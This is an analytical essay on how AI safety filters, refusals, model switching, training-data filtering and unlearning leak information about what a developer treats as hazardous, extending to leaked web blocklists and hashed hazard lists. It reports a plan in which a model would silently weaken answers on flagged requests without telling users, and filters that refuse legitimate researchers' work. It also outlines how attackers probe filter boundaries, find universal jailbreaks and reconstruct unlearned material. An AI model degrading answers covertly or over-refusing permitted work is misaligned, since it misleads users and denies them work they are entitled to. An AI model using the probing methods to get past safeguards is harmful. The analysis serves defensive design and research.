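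Both companies test their filters by giving outsiders more feedback than an ordinary attacker gets. Sharma and colleagues told their testers how the system was built and which submitted answers contained enough harmful detail to count. OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

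Tests like these are more convincing than tests that depend on keeping the boundary secret, because a determined attacker will learn part of the boundary. But testers can miss attacks that work. Sharma and colleagues' paid testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, which is one technique that works for most questions in a field. The automated attack that UK AISI reported later found one against Anthropic's classifiers.

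### Pauses, broken-off replies and visible switches

The limit of one bit per decision assumes that the user sees only whether the filter blocked her request, but most real systems show more.

In some higher-risk uses of Astra, for example, a filter monitors the model's activations. If they suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. A user who sees the reply pause and then resume can infer that she came close to the boundary. Because she can see three outcomes (no pause, a pause followed by the rest of the reply, or a block) instead of two, each decision can reveal up to 1.6 bits.

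This resembles the timing leak that AlFardan and Paterson exploited. OpenAI could hide the pause by delaying every reply by the same amount, but nearly all of those delays would affect people whose requests had raised no suspicion. Instead, according to an OpenAI help page, users may see a message that a request needs additional safety checks, with the option of retrying on a faster model that may be less capable.

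A reply that breaks off partway can disclose much more. A 500-word reply has about 500 places to stop, so the stopping point could carry up to 9 bits. The user also keeps everything the model wrote before the filter stopped it. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged the reply.

The classifier's training affects how precisely the stopping point identifies the harmful passage. The 2025 output classifier learned to predict from the opening whether the whole reply would be harmful, so it could stop a reply well before the harmful part. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to score a harmless opening as harmless even if something harmful follows. This reduces false alarms but probably also makes the stopping point more informative. A developer could avoid the problem by holding back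 the whole reply until the check finishes, but users would then have to wait for text that they can now read as it appears.

When a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 triggers a safety filter, a weaker model often answers instead. The user sees a notice explaining the switch and a label naming the model that wrote the reply. Anthropic currently sends blocked biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking techniques to Claude Opus 4.8, so the label alone can reveal which kind of filter the request triggered.

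Programs that use Fable 5 directly can get this information in a more convenient form. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* shows an example refusal labeled with the category "cyber". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists four types of filter for that model: cybersecurity, biology, the development of frontier language models, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's replies. If a system named one of four categories with every block, each decision could carry up to 2.3 bits.

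An honest user needs the same information. A biologist who learns that the biology filter blocked her request knows what to report and whether it's worth rewording the question. But neither she nor an attacker can be sure which text triggered the filter, because the checks also cover files, search results and the model's stored memories of the user.

It is hard to tell how often users see a switch. The website Tech Jack Solutions cites an early Anthropic figure of fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This is compatible with the 0.05% figure for the constitutional classifiers, since a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's filters cover more subjects.

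### Counting blocks across an account

Defenders also have an advantage because the requests that disclose the most make an attacker easier to detect. A decision discloses most when the filter is as likely to block the request as to let it through. If the filter blocks one in 2,000 ordinary requests, the average decision discloses about 0.006 bits. To get a full bit each time, an attacker must send requests that the filter blocks half the time, a thousand times the usual rate. After 20 requests, the attacker will have about ten blocks, while an ordinary account has about a 1% chance of having any.

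UK AISI found that its attack was hard to stop in any single exchange but set off many flags while it was learning. The institute recommends monitoring requests in batches. It notes in a separate blog post that its accounts were exempt from bans, so the result doesn't show how far the attack would have got from an ordinary account.

A limit on blocks reduces what an attacker can learn from one account, even if nobody investigates the account. Suppose the system suspends an account at its third block. A thousand decisions then have only about 167 million possible outcomes, so they disclose at most about 27 bits instead of 1,000. But an attacker with a hundred accounts can learn a hundred times as much, so the developer must also make accounts hard to obtain or detect when someone is using several together.

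Such a strict limit would be unfair to specialists. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model, but also 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If each of those mistaken refusals counted as a block, a biologist asking similar harmless questions would reach a third block after about 64 requests on average. This estimate is pessimistic because SecureBio's figures include evasive replies as well as outright blocks, and a biologist's everyday questions may be less sensitive than the test's. Still, 64 requests is far fewer than the 6,000 a user would average before a third block at Anthropic's rate of one in 2,000.

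OpenAI's rules are less mechanical. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, the company may review it with further software and sometimes by hand. OpenAI can then add monitoring, block more requests, ask the user to apply for verified access, or suspend the account. The system card calls acting against whole accounts "a coarse tool" that may affect valuable defensive work. Businesses that serve many people through one account can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

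OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the model itself refuses more kinds of potentially risky cyber assistance for accounts assessed as higher-risk. If an attacker's account is put in this group while he is testing the boundary, he learns less from later refusals about where the boundary lies for everyone else. But if the model starts refusing questions that it used to answer, he can infer that OpenAI has flagged his account.

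OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, does something similar. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that after repeated flags, OpenAI can send all of an account's requests to a weaker model until the user verifies their identity or the measure lapses. He also describes dozens of reports from developers whose legitimate work was flagged. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI expects these measures to affect a very small portion of traffic, but programmers who work on security every day are probably affected more often.

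### Enforcement that users can't see

A developer could hide most of this information from attackers by not telling anyone when a filter has acted. The system would return a weaker answer without notice, and the attacker would have to work out from the answer itself whether he had crossed the boundary.

The system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 said that the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness on them without notifying the user. In June 2026, after widespread complaints, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead. The programmer and blogger Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether.

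Switching a user to another model without notice can still leave traces in speed, style and technical records. In *Ask HN* (2026), a forum post from February, a Codex user described how the tool suddenly became slower and felt different. The user turned on the logs and found the name of an older model. This is a single unverified report, and according to Vaughan, OpenAI has since added a notice.

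Silently switching to a weaker model works best on users who can't judge the quality of the answer. These would include many novices seeking dangerous help because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, people without expertise can't easily check scientific claims. They would also include students with harmless questions, who may rely on a worse answer without knowing it. A skilled attacker could detect the switch by comparing the answer with what he knows the better model can do.

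The strongest objection to silently weakening answers is that filters sometimes flag legitimate requests by mistake. Someone who gets an open refusal can complain, reword the question or go elsewhere, but someone who gets a silently weakened answer doesn't know there is anything to appeal. She may spend days looking for a fault in her own work, or conclude that the model is bad at her subject.

When a filter is silent, developers also lose user complaints that help them find false alarms. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a forum discussion, Anthropic asks users to report mistaken flags through its feedback buttons or, for programs, an appeal form. It says these reports help it tune the classifiers. Users can't report mistakes by a filter they haven't noticed, so those mistakes are likely to last longer.

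Users may not get an explanation even when they can see that a safety system has intervened. A separate monitor on Astra can pause or end a conversation when it detects the model acting outside its user's instructions. OpenAI warns that it can't always give a detailed explanation, because it has promised some customers not to retain their data. Such promises limit what a developer can tell users about past decisions, and can also make it harder to connect suspicious requests.

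Delayed enforcement is often a better compromise. The filter still blocks the most dangerous requests immediately, but the system doesn't act against an account until it has examined a larger batch of requests. A user who is then suspended knows it and can appeal, but can't easily tell which of several hundred requests caused the suspension. Because the user may get useful answers before then, delay suits behaviour that becomes harmful only through repetition, and isn't enough where one answer could do serious damage.

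A successful appeal also reveals something about the boundary, since it shows that the developer considers the request acceptable. But if a person takes three days to review each appeal, an attacker who waits for each answer before filing the next appeal learns at most one bit every three days from the yes or no. At that rate, even singling out one rule from 1,024 would take him a month.

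## Can a language model decide to refuse from the question alone?

Some safety filters decide whether to refuse from the user's request alone, before the model writes anything. Such a filter can still reveal which question on a list is the dangerous one, even though it resembles a simulatable auditor in not using the answer. A simulatable auditor's denials disclose nothing because it works only from the questions and the replies already given.

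The clinic's staff can protect patients by deciding how to reply without opening a file. But if a receptionist has memorised the names of the ill patients and refuses to discuss anyone on that list, every refusal discloses an illness. She decides from the caller's question alone, but she already knows what is in the files. Similarly, developers train a filter on examples of requests they consider dangerous, so their knowledge of the hazards ends up in the filter's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

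### What the asker could have worked out

In Kenthapadi and colleagues' setting, everyone knows the auditor's rule and only the table is secret. With a safety filter, the rule itself can contain the secret. If the filter reads only the question, its refusals don't depend on the answer, but they aren't necessarily simulatable. A refusal is simulatable only if the asker can compute the decision from her question, the earlier replies and any rules the developer has published.

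What a user learns from a refusal depends on what she already knows. A beginner with the same list learns the hazard label for C, but a chemist who knows that C is dangerous expects the refusal and learns nothing from it. An auditor can record the answers it has given to each user, but a model's developer has no record of what a user learned at university. To protect the label from everyone, the developer needs a refusal rule that even the least informed user could apply.

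If the developer published the filter, anyone could run it to predict every decision. They could also run it on all eight candidates and read off the hazard label. Simulatability protects a secret only if the developer can publish the rule without revealing the secret.

A model that refuses without a separate filter is harder to classify. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) warns that a model can withhold an answer that is still easy to decode from its internal activations. A developer therefore can't assume that the answer doesn't influence the refusal, although its presence in the activations doesn't show that it does.

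Filters that read the model's reply are fully answer-dependent. This lets them pass a safe answer to an alarming question and block a harmful answer to an innocent one, but their decisions also disclose something about the reply. Such a filter may pass a vague or mistaken account of C, but would block an accurate and detailed one. A block therefore suggests both that C is dangerous and that the model could have explained it. A filter that reads only the question would treat both accounts alike.

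A simulatable auditor denies a question if any possible answer would expose someone's private data. Nobody can list every possible reply to a chemistry question, and for almost any such question, some possible reply would be dangerous. A developer who applied the auditor's test literally to a language model would have to make it refuse almost every chemistry question.

### Sixty-four questions, three of them hazardous

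Suppose a topic consists of 64 questions. A user knows that exactly three have hazardous answers, but not which three. The number of possible combinations is

(64 × 63 × 62) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 41,664

If the model refuses only the three hazardous questions out of 64, a user who asks all 64 learns which three are hazardous, which is 15.3 bits of information. If it refuses every question, she learns nothing about which are hazardous, but other users lose the answers to the 61 harmless ones.

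The developer could compromise by dividing the topic into groups and having the model refuse every question in a group that contains a hazard. If there are eight groups of eight questions and the three hazards are in different groups, the model refuses 24 questions, 21 of them harmless. The user can infer that each refused group contains one hazard. That leaves 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations, or 9 bits of uncertainty, so the refusals have revealed the other 6.3 bits.

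| Questions in each group | Questions refused | Harmless answers lost | Information disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 15.3 bits |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 9.3 bits |
| 8 | 24 | 21 | 6.3 bits |
| 16 | 48 | 45 | 3.3 bits |
| 64 (the whole topic) | 64 | 61 | None |

The three middle rows assume that the hazards are in different groups. Doubling the group size hides each hazard among twice as many questions. This saves one bit per hazard but slightly more than doubles the number of harmless answers lost.

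Hazards may well cluster, since dangerous questions often concern the same part of a subject. If all three are in one group of eight, the model refuses only eight questions, but its refusals disclose 9.5 bits, and three of the eight refused questions are hazardous. The developer could hide the clustering by having the model always refuse three groups, adding randomly chosen harmless groups when fewer than three contain hazards. In this case, the model would refuse another 16 harmless questions.

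None of the middle rows is simulatable, because the user can't predict which groups the model will refuse without knowing where the hazards are. Larger groups reveal less, but they still reveal something. With groups of eight, each refused question has a 12.5% chance of being hazardous, up from 4.7% before the user asked. A user who investigated all 24 refused questions would still find all three hazards, so the 21 harmless refusals would only slow her down.

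The random blanks that Glukhov and colleagues proposed disclose nothing if the system applies them equally to every question, but the system must withhold more answers when users can ask more questions. An attacker can start a fresh conversation each time, so the system can't rely on a record of his earlier questions. Under certain assumptions, *k* questions can together leak up to *k* times as much as one, so the developer has to divide the permitted leakage among them. Suppose the most revealing question would leak 2 units on their scale, and the developer will tolerate 0.5 units over ten questions. Each question may then leak 0.05 units on average, so the system can answer only one question in 40, even for honest users.

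### Rules that users can read

A language model can come closest to a simulatable refusal by following a published rule that covers a whole topic. If a developer announces that its model doesn't discuss candidates A to H, a user can predict the refusal to discuss C as easily as the refusal to discuss F.

Some existing rules come close to letting a model refuse from the question alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which describes a programme for security professionals, lists conduct that remains prohibited even for them, including creating or deploying malware, stealing data from other people's systems, and destructive or unauthorised testing. These rules name activities, so a refusal to write malware doesn't tell the user which flaw in which program is worth attacking.

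Refusals under such rules reveal information in borderline cases, where someone has to judge whether the rule covers the request. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from an intruder who wants to break into a system that uses it. A model's decision depends on judgements it learned in training, which the user can't compute. Vaguer rules produce more of these cases. Publishing a ban on anything that could help someone cause harm, for example, does little to help users predict what a model will refuse.

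Clear, broad rules are more predictable, but they also obstruct more legitimate work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The refusal rates in *RefusalBench* give an idea of how large this problem can be. The benefit of a topic rule is harder to measure, because nobody seems to have measured how much information refusals leak without one.

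### Deciding by who asks

A developer can keep a broad refusal rule but turn away fewer legitimate requests by exempting people it has reason to trust. OpenAI does this in cybersecurity, arguing that the same request can be defensive or harmful, so the wording alone doesn't show which it is. Its programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company later added tiers for people who provide more evidence that they are defenders. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, reported that April's expansion would cover thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model with fewer restrictions on security work.

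The conditions for biology are stricter. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts organisations, which must prove their identity and show that the research fits their institution's mission. They must also guard against insider threats, with measures such as regular reviews of who has access and a named person who watches for such threats. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI also offers a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that only selected business customers could use it at first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), updated in September, extends access to eligible organisations worldwide.

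A user's identity is a good basis for simulatable refusal, because she already knows whether the developer has verified her. Suppose the model refuses all 64 questions from unverified users and answers all 64 for verified ones. Users can predict every refusal, so they can't use the refusals to pick out the three hazards. Only unverified users lose the 61 harmless answers.

However, unverified users of these programmes still get answers to many questions about biology and security, so refusals still show which questions the model treats as dangerous. Verified users also get some refusals, and these can be more revealing. If the model refuses 24 of the 64 questions for ordinary accounts but only the three hazardous ones for verified accounts, a verified user gets 21 more answers and learns all three hazard labels. The refusals she gets disclose 15.3 bits, compared with 6.3 for an ordinary account.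 Someone who borrowed her account could note the three refusals and look for the answers elsewhere. The rules on insider threats therefore protect the hazard labels as well as the answers.

Verification disadvantages people who can't prove that their work is legitimate. An amateur or a scientist between jobs has no organisation to apply through for biology access. Applicants also have to tell OpenAI what they are working on, which a company developing a new drug may want to keep secret. The published figures show how many people have access, but not how many honest applicants OpenAI has turned away or how often verified users have misused the models.

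### A refuser that can't tell the hazards apart

The receptionist who had memorised the list could reveal it only because she could tell the ill patients from the others. A new receptionist who recognised none of the names couldn't refuse selectively. Something similar may be possible with language models.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages from which they had removed medical content, sometimes only a few words at a time. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge. They then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on pages with the medical words removed refused new health questions about twice as often as a model trained on everything, and refused hardly any more of the ordinary questions. This suggests that a model can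 learn to recognise what it should refuse with little knowledge of the subject.

The proposed explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than telling safe text from dangerous text. Removing whole documents worked much less well, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the filtered models' activations. These could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as classifiers trained on an unfiltered model, but they struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. The second result matters most for hazard labels. If a model can't distinguish the questions within a topic, it can't single out the hazardous ones, so its refusals reveal the topic and little else. This limitation is an advantage for a model that refuses questions,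 though Rathi and Radford count it as a drawback because a developer couldn't set different rules for different parts of medicine.

A developer could place a model like this in front of a more knowledgeable one and let it decide which questions to forward. Nobody tested that arrangement in the study, where each model refused on its own behalf. It would fail if the developer removed too little text. If the missing text covered only the three hazardous questions out of 64, the first model would find only those three unfamiliar and single them out. Even if the developer removed more, a slight difference between the questions might remain, and a user could detect it by asking many times. At best, the developer gets a topic-wide refusal, which loses the usual 61 harmless answers and adds the expense of training a second model.

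### Leaving the knowledge out of training

If the main model never learned the hazardous facts, it doesn't need to refuse questions about them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They removed documents that might teach a model about dual-use biology, trained several models from scratch and compared them with one trained on the unfiltered data. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

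The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, with no visible loss in unrelated subjects. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation for training. The filtered models still resisted learning the removed material through 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of similar text. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining.

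Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. With individual words removed from its training data, their largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Filtering also made the models slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to the one removed. Both teams used substitutes for dangerous knowledge and models far smaller than today's leading ones.

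A model's ignorance can also reveal that a substance is hazardous. If a model explains seven candidates in detail but can't describe the eighth, a user may suspect the eighth, much as the missing papers on fission alerted Flerov. This is weaker evidence than a refusal, because a model may lack information about a substance that few people have written about. But a user can check by asking another developer's unfiltered model. The gap reveals less if harmless documents were removed along with the dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so as not to miss dangerous documents, and this would also make a hazard harder to locate.

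Developers' published accounts don't show whether they leave wide or narrow gaps. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large companies mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none said precisely what it had removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future filtering.

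Filtering a model's training data can't stop it from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the abstract came with the question, so a model with a search tool could regain much of what it had missed in training. As the researchers point out, a person could search without the model, so the model may add little. A different safeguard, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material, reduced this use of supplied text. But no model withstood an attack that combined supplied text with retraining.

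O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that companies could make use of this weakness by training a model without the hazardous material, keeping that material in a separate database, and connecting the database only for trusted users. Without the database, the model couldn't reveal a hazardous fact by refusing to state it, just as a chatbot can't reveal a password that its developer left out of the context. Whether the database was connected would depend on the user's status, which she already knows. They didn't test the idea. It would also have the problems of verification, and if the database covered only the hazards, gaps in the model's knowledge would still show which facts were hazardous.

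### What unlearning leaves behind

Because training a large model from scratch is expensive, developers would rather remove knowledge from a model they already have. Many unlearning methods do this by teaching the model to refuse or deny knowledge when asked about the removed material, which brings back the problem that refusals reveal information.

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tested whether an outsider could discover what a developer had removed from a model. They applied three unlearning methods to three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their automated attacker had access only to the models' written replies and a set of questions that the developer hadn't removed. It identified the forgotten subject in every run and reconstructed between 86% and 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the data set.

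The reconstructed lists contained mistakes, and the three methods differed in how much they gave away:

| Unlearning method | Forgotten questions that the attacker found | Share of the attacker's list that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 97% | 59% |
| NPO | 94% | 53% |
| LUNAR | 78% | 80% |

DPO and NPO train the model away from its old answers, and their refusals spread to neighbouring questions. LUNAR pushes the model towards the internal state in which it would honestly say "I don't know". This hid more of the forgotten questions, though not most of them. The over-refusal under DPO and NPO partly hid the secret and accounts for many of the wrong entries on the attacker's lists, but the attacker still found the right subject.

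The usual tests of unlearning would have missed this, because they check only whether the model still gives the old answer. In one set of tests, models treated with NPO gave replies that shared no words with the correct answers, but the attacker still recovered 96% of the questions. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant whose developer has removed the fact that a named patient received HIV treatment. An unusual refusal on that subject reveals the connection even if the model never states it.

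These experiments used benchmark data, and the main ones removed only one subject at a time. They also assumed that the forgotten subject appeared among the questions the model still answered. That assumption fits the user who has a list of candidates and wants to know which one the developer singled out.

Outsiders can sometimes detect unlearning even from questions unrelated to the removed material. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from the originals. With NPO, the classifiers achieved high accuracy on every model tested, using only written replies to unrelated questions. With RMU, a method that disturbs the model's internal processing of the removed topic, accuracy on unrelated exam questions ranged from 96% for the largest model to 54%, close to guessing, for the smallest. Chen and colleagues could also tell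 whether a particular question belonged to the removed material more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test required the probabilities that the model gave to its words, which not every service provides.

Unlearning also tends to leave some knowledge in place. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested models with wordings that the unlearning process hadn't used. Three common methods suppressed only the wordings they had trained on, and between 77% and 87% of the models they produced still retained the facts. Only three of 820 models passed all three of the study's fixed tests, although the study attributes this to the strictness of the tests. This combination is bad for hazard labels because the model's odd behaviour can identify the hazard while a reworded question may still bring out the answer.

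Removing material from a model also damages neighbouring knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that the damage fades with distance from the removed material but doesn't disappear. Honest users therefore get worse answers on related topics. In principle, the damage also gives an attacker another clue to what the developer removed, because it is worst close to that material.

Even perfect removal can disclose the removed data to someone who has the model from before and after. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) explains that the two versions differ only because of the removed data, so comparing them can reveal information about that data. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) showed this for simple models that were completely retrained without the deleted record, so faulty unlearning can't explain the leak. A reader who compares two censored copies of a memo uses the same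 method. A developer can avoid creating a second version by filtering the data before the first release. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't recall them, and anyone who kept them can compare them with a version released after a later removal.

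## Do published lists of hazards and blocked terms help the people they are meant to stop?

A user who wants to know which of eight candidates a model treats as dangerous has to ask about each one. Governments and companies often publish that kind of information, so anyone can read it all at once. They list the organisms that a laboratory needs a licence to keep, the goods that a firm needs permission to export, and the subjects that a chatbot must not help with.

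Suppose a field has 10,000 known organisms, a regulator lists 60 as dangerous, and ten of those would suit a particular attacker. If he investigated organisms at random, he would look into about 909 on average before finding a suitable one, or 5.5 if he chose only from the list. If he had a textbook that discusses 100 dangerous organisms, including the ten that suit him, he would need about nine investigations without the list, so the list would save him fewer than four. How much the list helps him depends mostly on what he could already find in a library.

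### When attention is the hazard

The usual term for this kind of risk, "information hazard", comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The forms it distinguishes include data hazards, which come from specific details such as a blueprint, and idea hazards, which come from a general idea that may be enough for someone able to work out the details. Attention hazards come from pointing to ideas or data that are already public.

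Published lists mainly create attention hazards. Bostrom argues that an adversary must search through countless ways to do harm to find the best one, so anything that directs him to a few potent options saves him work. The better defenders are at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more their conclusions help him. Secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

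There is some historical evidence that public concern about a weapon can encourage others to pursue it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took this as a sign that they considered such weapons useful, and began its own programme. Much later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one. These are claims about motive, and either programme might have begun anyway. In both cases, Western concern drew attention to a whole class of weapons without depending on a list of agents, so even a vague disclosure can be unsafe. Such a disclosure can matter a great deal to someone who had never considered the class, but it adds little once everyone has heard of it.

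Lewis and colleagues add that the danger depends on who the adversaries are. A few sophisticated adversaries probably know the easily discovered hazards already, so publishing these mostly helps defenders. If the adversaries are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy insight may give most of them an idea they would never have had. In the laboratory trial, beginners failed despite knowing what to make, which suggests that unskilled adversaries would still face much harder obstacles afterwards.

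### What publication is good for

Without a published list, people can't be expected to comply. A microbiologist can't apply for a licence if she doesn't know her organism requires one, and a court can hardly punish her for keeping it. Publication also lets countries coordinate. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, publishes common lists for export control so that a buyer refused by one member can't just buy from another.

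Outsiders can also correct a published list. This matters in biology because, as Lewis and colleagues argue, no clear line separates information useful only for harm from everything else. US law requires the government to review its list of controlled pathogens and toxins at least every two years, and scientists can publicly object to an entry.

One of Lewis and colleagues' case studies shows how withholding information can preserve a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new variety of a toxin and concluded that existing antitoxins did not work against it. With the journal's agreement, they published the toxin's name and their finding but withheld the genetic sequence, so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. Other laboratories needed the sequence to check the finding, and its absence also severely limited how many could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received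 the organism, they found that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin.

It is also hard to hide a hazard once it has drawn attention. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over whether to publish something draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear. Discussion can have this effect even without a dispute. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, describes how researchers published methods for assembling a virus, and media coverage then explained the implications and spread them efficiently.

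### Category, name, specification and reason

A list can be more or less detailed, and both the benefits and the risks change with the level of detail:

| What the list discloses | What it does for honest readers | What it does for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A category, such as "toxins of this class" | Shows roughly which work needs permission | Little, unless the class is new to him |
| A named item, such as candidate C | Shows exactly what the rule covers | Gives him the hazard label |
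| An exact specification of C | Lets software check an order automatically | May give him part of what he needs to make it |
| The reason for listing C | Lets experts challenge the entry | Helps him rank the entries and look for unlisted ones |

In the example with 10,000 organisms, the names alone reduce the average search from 909 organisms to 5.5. Giving reasons that identify the ten suitable organisms would reduce it further, to one. This is a much smaller saving, but reasons carry another risk. Someone who learns that C is on the list because it has a certain property can look for that property in organisms the regulator has overlooked.

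The reasons for a listing are also the part critics need most. Without them, a scientist can see that C is on the list but not which claim about it to dispute. A regulator could publish a short reason in general terms and show the full one to reviewers who must keep it confidential.

Governments have mostly chosen to publish names. The US list and the Australia Group's lists both name individual pathogens and toxins. Many of these had been in textbooks for decades or part of state weapons programmes before anyone listed them, so the names give a specialist little new information. Export lists often also specify equipment by its performance. Customs officers need the exact threshold, but publishing it also shows buyers which machines fall just below it.

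No public account of an attack or foiled plot seems to show that the people involved chose an agent because a control list named it. This is only mildly reassuring, because such plots are rare and investigators seldom publish how the plotters chose an agent.

Vague lists also have drawbacks, as American suppliers of synthetic DNA found in 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that a federal standard was due to change on 13 October. Suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble something on a government list. A rule about function can cover hazards that nobody has named, and it doesn't single out any item. But suppliers needed guidance to apply it, and the promised guidance had not appeared eleven days before the deadline.

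### Blocklists that leaked

Control lists are public from the start, so they provide little evidence of what goes wrong when a list is secret. Leaked lists of blocked websites and words are better evidence.

In 2009 Australia's media regulator kept a secret list of web pages it judged prohibited. Makers of filtering software used the list, and the government planned to have internet providers block such pages for everyone. That March, WikiLeaks published 2,395 addresses that it said came from the list. The minister responsible disputed this because the regulator's list was less than half as long. He later acknowledged that a second leaked version seemed close to the real one.

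The first version of the list contained addresses of child abuse material. Journalists also found online poker sites, Wikipedia pages, and the websites of a dentist, a tour operator and a boarding kennel. The dentist said that intruders had once put pornographic material on his site and that he had fixed the problem long before. As with a silent safety filter, owners who didn't know their sites were listed couldn't appeal.

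The objection to the leak is serious because a list of abuse sites is also a directory for people who want to visit them. Nobody seems to have measured whether people used it that way. There is some evidence that leaks of similar lists in Europe had a benefit. In 2010 AK Zensur, a German group that campaigned against web blocking, checked 167 addresses from leaked lists and found abuse material at only three. It told the hosting companies, which removed the material within hours. The group wanted to show that deletion works better than blocking, and it checked only a small sample, but its result suggests that authorities had left some material online when they could have had it removed.

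In China, many apps have stored their lists of blocked words on the user's phone or computer, usually encrypted. Researchers have recovered these lists by taking the software apart. In 2008, the list of blocked words in the Chinese version of Skype led Nart Villeneuve of the University of Toronto to discover surveillance that users had not known about. The software filtered certain words and also uploaded messages containing them to a server, where poor security let anyone read them.

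Later work suggests that Chinese game companies largely had to guess what the authorities wanted them to block, contrary to the common assumption that the government wrote the lists. Jeffrey Knockel and his colleagues collected more than 180,000 blocked keywords from Chinese mobile games. The lists varied greatly from game to game, though games from the same company tended to have similar ones. If the government had sent every company the same list, they should have been nearly identical. A company that has to guess and fears punishment for missing a word has good reason to block too many.

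Someone who reads a published list of blocked terms can avoid them and get past the filter. Whether this counts as misuse depends on what the filter is for. The people these filters are meant to stop include ordinary users who want to discuss politics, and helping them is one reason to publish the lists. The research shows what companies blocked, but there is little evidence of how many users read the published lists or changed their wording because of them.

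### Lists in the form of fingerprints

A list that software has to consult can't be locked away, but it can be distributed in unreadable form by publishing hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and there is no practical way to run the function backwards. A filter can therefore hash the address that a user types and check whether the result is on the list, without containing any readable addresses.

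But an attacker who has the list can also hash every address he can think of and look for matches. Germany's secret list of websites considered harmful to young people came out this way in 2014. The authorities had given it to makers of routers and filtering software as about 3,000 hashes. Someone extracted it from a router, tried large numbers of known addresses, and published nearly all of the entries in readable form. Many of the addresses no longer worked, so this secret list had also gone without basic maintenance.

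Hashing protects an entry only if nobody can guess it. Hashing works well for a long random password but badly for anything in a public catalogue, such as web addresses, names of diseases or published genomes. An attacker who has only candidates A to H to consider can use a computer to try all eight in far less than a second.

An attacker can also guess the genetic sequences of real organisms, though they look much harder, by testing only the stretches that occur in public databases. This skips nearly all the possibilities, because DNA has four bases and a stretch of 30 therefore has 4³⁰ possible sequences, or about a billion billion. If the databases contain ten trillion stretches, an attacker making a billion attempts a second would finish in under three hours.

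To prevent this, the keeper of the list can mix a secret key into the hash. Without the key, an attacker can't compute fingerprints himself. He has to send each guess to the keyholder, who can limit the number of guesses. At a million guesses a day, ten trillion would take more than 27,000 years. The limit wouldn't stop him from testing the eight candidates, which takes only eight guesses.

### Checking DNA orders without showing the list

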